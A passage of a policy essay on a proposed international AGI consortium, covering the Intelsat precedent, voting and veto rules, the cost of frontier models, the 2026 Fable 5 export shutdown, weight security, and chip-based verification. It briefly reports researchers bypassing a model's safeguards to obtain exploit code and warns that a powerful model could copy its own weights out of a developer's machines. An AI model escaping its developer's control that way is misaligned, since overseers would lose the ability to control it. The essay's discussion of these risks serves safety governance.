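| 1996 | 139 | 19% of investment |
| 2001 | 148 | 21.8% of investment |

From the mid-1980s the American government encouraged private companies to compete with Intelsat, and undersea fiber-optic cables took much of its telephone traffic. Competitors complained that Intelsat paid little tax and was immune from lawsuits. Some of its owners thought it made decisions too slowly to keep up with new technology, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Developing countries resisted change the most because they feared losing affordable service.

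The US Congress passed a law in 2000 to push Intelsat into private ownership, and in 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a company in Bermuda, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004). A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure that poorer countries kept their connections. SES, a satellite company in Luxembourg, announced in July 2025 that it had completed its purchase of Intelsat (SES, 2025).

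The arrangement did what its sponsors wanted and lasted for decades, but rich countries lost interest once they had other suppliers and the Cold War was over. Countries that rely on a share of AGI's benefits should expect a similar loss of interest if those benefits are offered to win their support.

### Where the comparison fails

Communications satellites had military uses, but armed forces could build separate systems for secret work. An AGI that can do almost any job can also plan an attack, and a purely civilian version would be harder to build than a civilian satellite. Forethought acknowledges that this makes sharing harder and suggests giving full technical access only to a few founders. This might work, but the other members would be paying for a system they could not examine. The original Intelsat could share more with its members, who could generally use inventions made under its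 contracts without paying royalties and ran their own ground stations.

The allies have more bargaining power than in 1964, when European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they didn't have the technology. Today the United States depends on a Dutch company, ASML, for machines used to make advanced chips, and on TSMC in Taiwan for the chips themselves. This dependence could win the allies better terms, but it might also slow negotiations. They have a reason to negotiate early, because they could lose this advantage if the United States developed its own suppliers or bought enough chips to build AGI.

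The most worrying difference is in the promise to renegotiate. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States traded later influence, which it would probably have lost anyway, for early control. A lead in AGI might grow instead. The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, so the United States might be negotiating when it least needs anyone else's agreement.

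The 1964 agreement was more specific. Intelsat's committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The new terms had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union and give all participants a chance to influence policy. The new terms still took effect three years late, and the old ones stayed in force until then. The AGI draft sets a deadline but no procedure for meeting it and no consequence for missing it. The founders could add a consequence now, for instance by agreeing that the American share of the votes will fall to 40% on that date if they have not signed a new treaty.

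### Objections and replies

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that allies have reason to join a project in which the United States wins every ordinary vote, because a say in a few crucial decisions brings most of the benefits of an international project. If allies asked for more, Washington might build AGI alone, leaving them with no say. There is some evidence that allies accept such terms. Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with about 3% and 1% of the votes, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026).

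This is a good answer only if the list of major decisions covers the dangerous ones, and the list has gaps. It omits starting a much larger training run. It also omits the budget, although budgets were among the fourteen protected matters at Intelsat. A supermajority would have to approve a general policy on safe development, but the United States could make the individual decisions under it. The list includes "when to deploy a model", but the draft doesn't say whether this covers use inside the project. A model that speeds up AI research could change the balance of power before anyone outside the project used it. The list should cover both large training runs and internal use.

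A longer list would slow the project, which could then fall behind its competitors or handle a dangerous system badly. Bureaucracy is already one of Forethought's main worries. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) argue that the underlying problem is designing a rule that lets a group decide efficiently while protecting its members' legitimate interests. Requiring everyone's agreement protects each member but makes action difficult. Forethought summarizes a survey of about 1,000 delegates to international organizations, in which those whose organizations decided by consensus tended to think their organizations were worse at solving problems.

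The plan avoids much of this delay by letting the United States run the project day to day. The founders could avoid more of it by agreeing in advance on the tests a model must pass, instead of debating each deployment from scratch. They shouldn't copy Intelsat's 60-day rule for safety decisions. A delay in choosing a satellite only cost money, but weakening the veto after 60 days would give a government a reason to wait until the doubters could no longer stop an unsafe model.

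The founding group is also unrepresentative, with less than a tenth of the world's people. Forethought admits that this is unjust but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any real international control. The case of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, supports this view, because the United States refused to join when it didn't get weighted voting. Taiwan is left out of the founding group to make China more likely to join as an ordinary member, though Taiwan could still buy shares under the name "Chinese Taipei". This is an awkward compromise, since the country that makes the most important chips would have no say in whether the founders consent to a major decision.

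Forethought also defends a coalition of democracies on principle. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. It then argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies representation by a hundred million, while including all eight billion multiplies it by only another 80. That is a good reason to put avoiding dictatorship first, but not to leave out most of humanity, because the second step adds far more people than the first. The survey is a reason to be cautious about giving some governments votes, but it doesn't justify denying their citizens a guaranteed share of the benefits.

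At Intelsat, a country gained votes as it used the system more. Forethought prefers fixed voting shares after AGI because a government might otherwise gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. It acknowledges that fixed shares could become less and less representative. A scheduled renegotiation would help, as long as it takes place.

Putting all AGI development in one project also concentrates power. Forethought replies that several governments can resist if one of them becomes authoritarian. By contrast, a company's AGI might obey its chief executive, who could then ignore the board. The draft treaty would also prevent the project from making an AI loyal to one country or person. These checks protect the founders from one another better than they protect everyone else. If six founders, including the United States, agreed to use AGI against an outside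 country, they could have enough votes to do it, and no independent developer could offer that country a comparable system.

The hardest question may be why the United States would join. By joining, it could share the costs, attract foreign researchers who might refuse to work for an American monopoly, and get first claim on scarce chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets or bar their citizens from working on American AI projects. Forethought concedes that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that losing the race could leave them powerless. It also argues that the threats need not be very convincing, because the United States would give up so little by joining.

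That last point is true, but each concession that makes the plan easier for Washington to accept also makes it less useful to the allies. The allies should accept nothing less than the founders' veto over major decisions, because without it they would be helping to pay for an American project.

### Compared with the alternatives

Forethought compares its preferred project, a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, with three other ways of developing AGI.

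| Alternative | Advantages of the coalition | Disadvantages of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | It limits any one country's power, seems more legitimate and is likelier to share benefits. Pooled resources might give it a longer lead, and so more time to pause. | It is more bureaucratic, and with more participants it may find secrets harder to protect. |
| Private companies under regulation | It is likelier to be the only developer of AGI, which reduces racing. Governments may improve security. | It concentrates power and may reduce innovation. |
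| A global project led by the United Nations | It is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and is less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council. | It is less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict. |

The case for a consortium is strongest when the alternative is a project run by the US government alone. If Washington is going to build AGI anyway, giving its allies a veto is an improvement, and the main drawback is some loss of speed and secrecy. The case is weaker when the alternative is regulated companies, because several competing companies also limit one another's power. Creating a monopoly to prevent a race makes sense only if the race is more dangerous than the monopoly, which depends on how quickly AI improves and how hard it is to control.

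Forethought leans toward the international project but is not confident in it, and has no current plans to develop the idea further. The note's author has become more hesitant since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that AI's self-improvement will be relatively modest, and that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Both changes favor private development with regulation. He still thinks the details are worth working out, because a sudden shock could make political leaders want an international project quickly, leaving them little time to design one.

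## Paying for a joint project and reaching the frontier

America's allies could bargain harder over a joint AGI project if they could build a competitive model without the United States. Estimates of the cost run from tens of billions of dollars to about $500 billion. The range is wide partly because some estimates cover training one model, while others cover an organization that can keep training better ones.

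### Four ways to get frontier AI

Abecassis and colleagues, who proposed the partnership of bridge powers, compare it with three other ways for a country to get the best AI.

| Option | Does it keep up with the frontier? | Does it protect sovereignty? | Is it affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Nearly, though foreign customers may get them months late | No, because the supplier can restrict or end the service | Cheap at first, with lasting dependence |
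| Adopt open-weight models | No, and the gap could grow if governments restrict releases | Partly | Cheap |
| Back national champions (domestic AI companies) | No, because each country works alone | Partly, though the companies may need foreign owners | Expensive, since every country pays for the same work |
| Form a partnership | Yes, by pooling resources and choosing research carefully | Yes, through joint control and guaranteed access | Yes, because members share the cost |

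The comparison favors the partnership because it judges the other three options by how they work today and the partnership by how its supporters hope it will work. A partnership that missed its deadlines, or divided its money among its members' favorite companies, would end up much like the national champions. The memo is also inconsistent about how far open-weight models trail closed ones. This comparison puts the gap at more than six months, but a later passage gives only three months for certain capabilities. The difference matters because a country that can download a model only three months behind has little reason to spend billions on its own.

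Abecassis and colleagues reply that staying behind gets more expensive every year. The leading countries spend the money they earn from each model on the next, while every business that uses a weaker model is a little less productive. If AI systems take over much of AI research, the developers with the best systems will also improve them fastest.

### The Fable 5 interruption

The memo warned in November 2025 that a foreign supplier might cut off its customers completely. Seven months later, the US government showed how quickly this could happen.

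Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving either version to foreign nationals. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

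The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, prompting it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding. If it is right, the order took Fable 5 away from millions of people while other models could still do what worried the government.

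Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the order's unusual legal basis. The department sent a letter telling one company that it now needed a license for a particular export. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It is unclear whether either covers a chatbot, because users receive its answers but not its weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government might argue that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on many of its answers. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order.

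Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, 19 days after the order. Sobhan (2026) lists the conditions in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, a report by the broadcaster DW. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its promises.

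America's allies arrived unsettled at a G7 summit a few days after the order, Euronews reported in *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026). In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argues that Washington had not thought about them at all. On this account, it wanted to deal with a domestic security problem quickly and used export controls, the strongest tool available, and the allies lost access as a side effect.

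Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, agrees that Europe was not the target but thinks its fears are overblown, because a government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling. But Reiners also reports that the European Union asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models when it joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains, and did not get even an informal promise.

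The lack of hostile intent is not very reassuring. Losing its AI system harms a hospital just as much when the order was about something else, and good relations with Washington offer little protection against a decision made without regard to foreign policy. Switching to another American company would not have solved the problem either, because OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that same month at the government's request.

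But the interruption does not prove that every country needs a share in a frontier model. Customers lost something that had been on sale for three days, and could go back to what they had used the week before. A country with a good open-weight model already running on its own computers would have had a substitute for most purposes. The episode would justify the cost of building a frontier model only if the best models were so far ahead that no substitute would do.

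### Compute, people and the cost of training

The bridge powers start far behind. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. By their count, large computing clusters in October 2025 held the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined.

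They expected much of the missing capacity to come from five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. The European Union did not open bidding until the end of July 2026, though it now wants seven sites. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that it is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, is more skeptical, noting that only about €1 billion is committed and that the chips will still be American. Electricity can also cost two or three times as much in the European Union as in the United States or China. Seven finished sites would still have at least 700,000 chips, enough to change what a European project could attempt, although the project would probably have to share them with other customers.

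The figures on talent look much better. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. That would include a Canadian who has spent a decade at an American company. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that the partnership could "call home" many of the 87, but the count doesn't show who would move. Citations are also a poor guide to the skills in shortest supply. Leicht thinks a new project would mainly need people who have recently worked at a frontier developer, because they know techniques that the companies don't publish.

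The memo bases its projection of training costs on xAI's Grok 4, which cost $480 million to train in 2025, excluding staff. It assumes that the cost of the leading training run will keep growing 2.4-fold a year, as it did from 2016 to 2024, so the projected cost n years after 2025 is $0.48 billion × 2.4ⁿ. The memo also projects that the price of the leading computing cluster will grow 1.9-fold a year from $3 billion in 2025.

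| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projection for a single training run may be slightly high so far. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run with a public cost estimate, and in July 2026 that estimate was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. But developers disclose less than they used to, so the chart may be missing the most expensive runs.

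The cost of a training run greatly understates the cost of competing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023.

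Much of that money pays for serving customers, which a new project could avoid at first. But if even a quarter of it went to research, Anthropic would be spending $10 billion a year, about nine times the projected cost of a leading run in 2026. The cluster figures look low too. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent its Colossus cluster. A year's rent would be $15 billion, more than twice the purchase price the memo projected for the leading cluster.

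Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that keeping up takes many training runs and constant experiments, and that the infrastructure will cost tens of billions of dollars. The $6.6 billion figure is therefore not the price of joining the frontier in 2028.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Seven European countries have started a much smaller joint project. On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, describes a non-profit research lab committed to open science. It will start with more than €1 billion, of which private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add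 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers, also for five years. (A GPU-hour is one hour of running a GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI.) Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start.

A hundred million GPU-hours is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously for a year. That is slightly less than half the number in Jupiter, a German public supercomputer with 24,000 GPUs, and about a ninth of the number in one planned gigafactory. Leading American developers now build data centers at the one-gigawatt scale. By Leicht's figures, a gigawatt can run 500,000 to 600,000 of the latest chips, so such a data center would have around 50 times as many chips as EFAI, and newer ones than many public computers have.

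The computing time could still train a respectable model. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for an H100, a year's allocation comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, seven times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. But EFAI would have to give up all its other experiments for a year to train such a model. If it used a tenth of its compute for final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, it would have less for them than OpenAI used for GPT-4.

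EFAI's budget supports the same conclusion. If the €1 billion lasts five years, EFAI will have about $230 million a year. The computing time might be worth another $270 million a year, at the price per chip-hour that Leicht's estimates imply, for a total of about $500 million. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in less than five days.

EFAI's founders are not trying to match that. In their announcement, they say they want to go beyond large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and do research that takes too long for private investors and needs too much computing power for universities. They also hope to keep researchers in Europe and create new companies. EFAI therefore resembles the joint research body described earlier more than the partnership that Abecassis and colleagues want. It may be a good use of €1 billion, but it will not give Europe a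 replacement for an American model if the US government switches it off.

### What a full attempt would take

Leicht has estimated the cost of a project that might reach the frontier. He is skeptical of such projects, and calls his figures informed guesses that might be far off but have the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centers | $275–300 billion |
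| Public and rented computers until the data centers open | $25 billion |
| Energy and improvements to the grid | $13 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help with early research | $3 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |

The items add up to roughly $500 billion, though some estimates are less reliable than others. For example, Leicht budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers on $5–8 million a year, but at those salaries they would cost less than $5 billion over four years. Such errors hardly affect the total, because chips and data centers make up more than half of it. He assumes that the project would need about as much compute as one leading American developer already plans to add. If it needed only half that much, the total cost would fall by more than a quarter.

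Leicht's most likely members are the European Union, Canada and Australia. For them, $125 billion a year would be around half a percent of their combined economic output. They could afford it, as they have afforded other emergencies, but their leaders would have to defend the spending for years before anyone could use the result. This is why the $80 billion to reduce political opposition, which Leicht calls "a package of bribes", covers measures such as cheaper electricity and payments to regions with data centers.

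Even a well-funded project would face a problem of timing. Leicht thinks a well-run project might take about two years to deploy a frontier model. During that time it would need American AI agents to write much of its code, and their developers may not want to sell the best ones to a competitor. It would also need to recruit soon, because new staff bring their old employers' methods, and each person knows less as companies divide their research into more secretive teams.

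The project would depend even more on American chips. A government that blocks foreign access to a model could also block chip exports to a group of countries trying to build a rival one. It would have a much firmer legal basis for doing so, because a chip is clearly an export. A chip ban would take longer to cause harm than a block on model access, since installed chips keep working. Leicht suggests that members threaten to withhold what American chip production needs, including ASML's machines and, if Japan and South Korea joined, memory chips. He expects this to work mainly by giving Nvidia a reason to lobby for the project, and admits that it is highly risky.

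Members might also leave. Washington could offer one of them large data centers and an exemption from export controls, and Leicht doubts that Britain, for instance, would refuse. He proposes that members commit most of the resources in advance and lose their stake if they withdraw. EFAI is weaker on this point because its members are so far only "planning" to provide computing time.

Abecassis and colleagues also worry that joint projects move slowly. They propose that governments oversee the partnership while its appointed leaders make the daily decisions. Leicht would go further and keep officials out of the technical work entirely, with a senior minister from each country dealing with its government. Either arrangement could speed up research but would do little to shorten the years of negotiation before the research begins.

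### What a smaller project could achieve

Supporters of pooling have three main answers to the charge that a realistic project would be too small, too late and too slow. One is that the project could try different research approaches. Abecassis and colleagues note that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders. They argue that further progress may depend on better algorithms, where a small team could make a large difference. Leicht replies that the low training costs cited for Chinese models exclude experiments and most of the other work. He also thinks that if a better approach exists, a developer with far more compute will probably find it first.

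Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending helps explain how a smaller developer can keep up. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns this from the leader can repeat the result for a fraction of the cost. That is an argument for imitation, but EFAI plans to do original research, which is the expensive part, and to share it. If the lab discovers something important, American companies could apply it with 50 times the computing power. That would be good for science, and Europe might keep some of the researchers and new companies, but it would do little for European independence.

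The partnership might also give its members more bargaining power, both with American suppliers and over international rules. But they would have to use much of their existing power to protect the project. If they threaten to withhold ASML's machines to keep buying chips, they can't make the same threat to win guaranteed access to American models. For countries that mainly want reliable service, it makes sense to try for the guarantee first, since it would be far cheaper than the joint project. They should tie it to the supply of something the United States needs, because otherwise the United States could easily break its promise in the next security scare.

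A model short of the frontier is still useful. Abecassis and colleagues see a market for unusually reliable AI in industries that can't risk errors or loss of control, and a project without shareholders could concentrate on it.

Leicht doesn't think a second-place model is worth a large public project. He argues that a model months behind won't protect anybody if the United States locks away its best ones, and that if it doesn't, countries would do better to import those models and spend their money on using them well. This leaves out the situation Fable 5's customers faced, in which access was normally good but could disappear without notice. A somewhat weaker model is then valuable as a backup, like a hospital's generator in a power cut. Leicht grants that such models offer secure access for uses that don't need a frontier model, and would like governments to encourage companies to build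 them.

Open-weight models already provide much of this insurance at little cost. A jointly built backup would be worth paying for mainly if developers stopped releasing open-weight models, or if members had good reason to distrust the Chinese companies that make many of the best ones. Governments can prepare for either possibility without committing $500 billion at once. They could start with power connections and buildings, which take years to complete and could be used to run other developers' models if the members never trained their own. Buying chips early makes less sense, because newer ones soon outperform them.

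Before committing the larger sums, the members should agree on what result would justify continuing, such as a model no more than six months behind the leading ones by a fixed date, and on what each country would forfeit by leaving. Otherwise, they could easily end up with a project that costs far more than a research lab but never gets near the frontier.

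## Securing the project and restraining rivals outside it

A joint project lowers risk only if it keeps control of its model and isn't overtaken by a less careful developer. Thieves could copy the weights, one member could seize the system, or a rival could build something just as powerful with fewer precautions. Voting rules can't prevent any of these, because thieves, rivals and a government that has already taken over the data centers can all act without the project's approval.

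### Theft

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, defined five security levels for AI developers. They named each level for the strongest attackers it would probably keep away from the weights.

| Level | Attackers it would probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
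| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the best of those agencies |

Belfield wrote in the same year that no company had reached SL3. Companies may have improved since then, but a consortium would need much stronger security. Forethought's draft treaty defines a model as secure only if even a state-level cyberattack could not steal it, which means at least SL4 and probably SL5. A company is unlikely to reach that level alone. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites RAND's finding that stopping a determined state may be impossible without government help.

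That is a good reason to involve one government, but nine governments are harder to secure than one. Each new member brings more officials with access, more buildings and another intelligence service that a spy might already have penetrated. As an illustration, if each country's part of the project had an independent 2% chance of a serious breach each year, the chance of at least one serious breach across all nine would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. Only five of the nine founders, the Five Eyes countries, already have arrangements for sharing secrets.

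Extra members make a consortium harder to secure than a purely American project, but it could still be more secure than today's industry. Several companies now hold frontier models, and a thief needs to steal from only one of them. If a consortium replaced them all, governments could concentrate their best defenses on one set of weights.

Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful model could copy its own weights out of the developer's machines before training is finished. The project would therefore need its full security in place by the time training starts.

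### Seizure by one member

Forethought worries that the United States might take full control of the data centers once the project has created AGI, so it proposes three precautions. The project would put half of its computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centers down. The project would also, "if technically feasible," encrypt the weights and give each founder one part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed.

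Dividing the key is the easy part. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret so that a chosen number of people can recover it together, while any smaller group learns nothing. The project would encrypt the weights with a key, k, which is simply a very large number. It would then choose five random numbers, a₁ to a₅, and use them to define a curve:

y = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

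Each founder would receive one point on the curve. Six points are enough to work out the whole curve and therefore k, its height where x is zero. With only five points, every possible value of k remains equally likely.

But this protects only a stored copy. Ordinary chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, so during training the weights are unencrypted across the whole cluster. If the American government took over a data center while the model was running, its engineers could try to copy them. Some chips have secure enclaves, protected areas meant to hide data even from the computer's owner, but researchers with physical access to the machines have broken several kinds. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers also exist, but they are far too slow for a frontier model.

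The switches have a similar weakness. Any operator can turn off its own data center, and developers including OpenAI and Anthropic promised in November 2026 to have ways of shutting down models "within their control", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). But the founders of a consortium would need a switch that still works when the host government controls the building and wants to keep the machines on. The host could block a stop signal by unplugging the cable, so it would be better if the chips stopped whenever they no longer received new permission from the founders. Finke mentions similar proposals, in which countries hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, but assumes, to be cautious, that governments will not have this power.

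| Precaution | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers in several countries | The ability to build them | Any way to keep a host government out of its own half |
| Shut-off switches | Switches that the operator controls | A tested switch that works against a hostile host |
| Divided weights | Encryption with a divided key | A practical way to run a frontier model without exposing its weights to the host |

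The founders would also have to decide how many of them must agree to use a switch, which Forethought leaves open. If one is enough, a single hacked or blackmailed government could shut down a system that hospitals in dozens of countries rely on. If all nine must agree, the United States could block its use. Requiring four would match the founders' veto rule, which already lets any four of them block a major decision.

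The rule for decrypting the weights doesn't match the voting rules. Six of the other founders could combine their parts and run the model without the United States, although they could never win a vote without it. The United States would presumably insist that decryption always require its part. That scheme would be easy to design, but it would let the United States withhold the model from everyone else.

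The precautions are still worth something. If the data centers are spread out, a government that seized its own half would have only half the computing power, and it would have to act openly against eight allies. But the founders should treat this as a deterrent, and shouldn't give up other protections in exchange for a lock that nobody has built.

### Limiting outside training through chips

Forethought's plan bans members from training frontier models outside the project, because a careless rival could overtake even a perfectly secure project. A member granted an exception would have to accept oversight showing that its model could not do a meaningful share of AI research by itself, since a model that could might help the member overtake the project.

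Forethought also wants the project to outspend any rival, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The note's author accepts that this would bring AGI sooner and would "gladly" make that trade for more power to stop and start development. The trade is reasonable if the ban works, but if it fails, the project will have sped up the race without gaining the ability to pause.

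A training run above the limit on outsiders, 10²⁷ operations, would be hard to hide. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the rate used earlier for an H100 chip, it would take about 79,000 chips a full year. That is roughly seven years of the entire computing allocation of EFAI, the new European research lab. But the limit is only a rough guide to danger. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, then after three years about 10,000 chips could train an equally capable model in a year.

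Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement to get countries to accept limits. A country could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agency would also promote research and help countries share the benefits. The agreement is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections.

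Chips may be easier to control than nuclear materials and equipment. Belfield notes that each sensitive good on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Governments could use the same leverage at home by letting companies assemble very large numbers of chips only if they accept oversight.

Under Belfield's rule, outsiders could get advanced chips by respecting the training limit. This is a better incentive than Forethought's members-only rule, which gives even outsiders that respect the limit a strong reason to look for another supplier.

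A ban on chip sales gives leverage only over countries that need to import chips. A country that can make good enough chips has less to lose, and the ban doesn't affect chips it already owns. The NPT is also a mixed precedent. It has 190 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea left. Limiting the exceptions to four was a considerable success with nuclear weapons, but with AGI a single exception might be enough to defeat the purpose.

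### Checking that countries comply

Belfield would introduce the checks gradually:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a registry.
2. Sellers record each change of owner, and auditors check at random that the chips are where the registry places them.
3. Manufacturers build checking features into the chips, which might include location tracking.
4. The international agency uses the system to support its own inspections.

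A registry shows who has enough chips for a forbidden training run, but not whether anyone is carrying one out, so data centers would also regularly report to auditors how their chips are being used. The auditors could test the reports by sending a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, an idea Belfield takes from the researcher Yonadav Shavit. If a chip that is supposed to be idle doesn't answer in time, it may be working on something undeclared. The auditors learn only whether the chip is busy, so companies don't have to reveal their work. Inspectors would then visit to confirm that nobody had tampered with the chips and that their number matched the reports.

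These checks are strongest against a secret project that uses registered chips. They could miss chips that a country smuggled, made itself or bought before the registry began. They also measure the amount of computing rather than what a model can do, so enforcing the rule against models that automate AI research would require testing the models directly. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. That is a serious problem if AGI arrives sooner, and a reason to start with the registry, which needs no new chip design.

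Some governments have asked for an institution that could do this work. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called in September 2026 for tighter control of frontier AI. They make three requests in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published:

- Companies should develop transparent safety procedures, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
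- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted testing.
- UN members should build on existing arrangements and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on September 22 that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call. The initial list of signatories included only four of the nine founders that Forethought has in mind: Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. The Dutch have leverage through ASML's chipmaking machines, but the countries that design most of the best chips and train most of the best models were missing.

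The gap has since narrowed a little. Government.nl lists Britain, France and Japan among the signatories of the Paris declaration of November 9, in which governments and companies promised common methods for evaluating models and better reporting of incidents. The United States took part in the discussions but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French safety group, said it lacked teeth. The two texts show that many governments want some kind of verification, but neither gives anyone the right to inspect a data center or refuse to sell a chip.

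### Safeguards inside the project

A project without rivals could still build something dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends safeguards for a US government AGI project, and most of them would also suit a consortium.

The people who measure the risk would be separate from those who manage it. At each checkpoint, a monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and internal auditors would check whether the project was handling risk properly. Work would stop unless the developers could present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the next stage is acceptably safe. A board of technical experts would have legal power to block a new training run or wider permissions for a model. Technical staff and leaders could each call an emergency pause.

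Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list, and whenever "effective compute", which takes account of better algorithms as well as more computing, grew by a set factor. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025, OpenAI used a factor of 2, Anthropic 4 and Google DeepMind 6. If Forethought's project tripled its effective compute in one step, OpenAI's rule would require a new evaluation and the other two would not. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to set its reporting thresholds well below the point at which it would have to stop, so that leaders have time to react.

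They would also need plans for what to do next. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes writing these in advance for five emergencies: the discovery of an unacceptable risk, a threat of military action, an adversary's development of AGI, the theft of the weights and an attempt by insiders to seize power. Planning ahead is sensible because the people in charge will have strong reasons to continue when evidence of an emergency arrives. They may have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and believe that a rival is close behind. A plan that already specifies who stops the training run, whom they tell and what they offer the rival is harder to dismiss.

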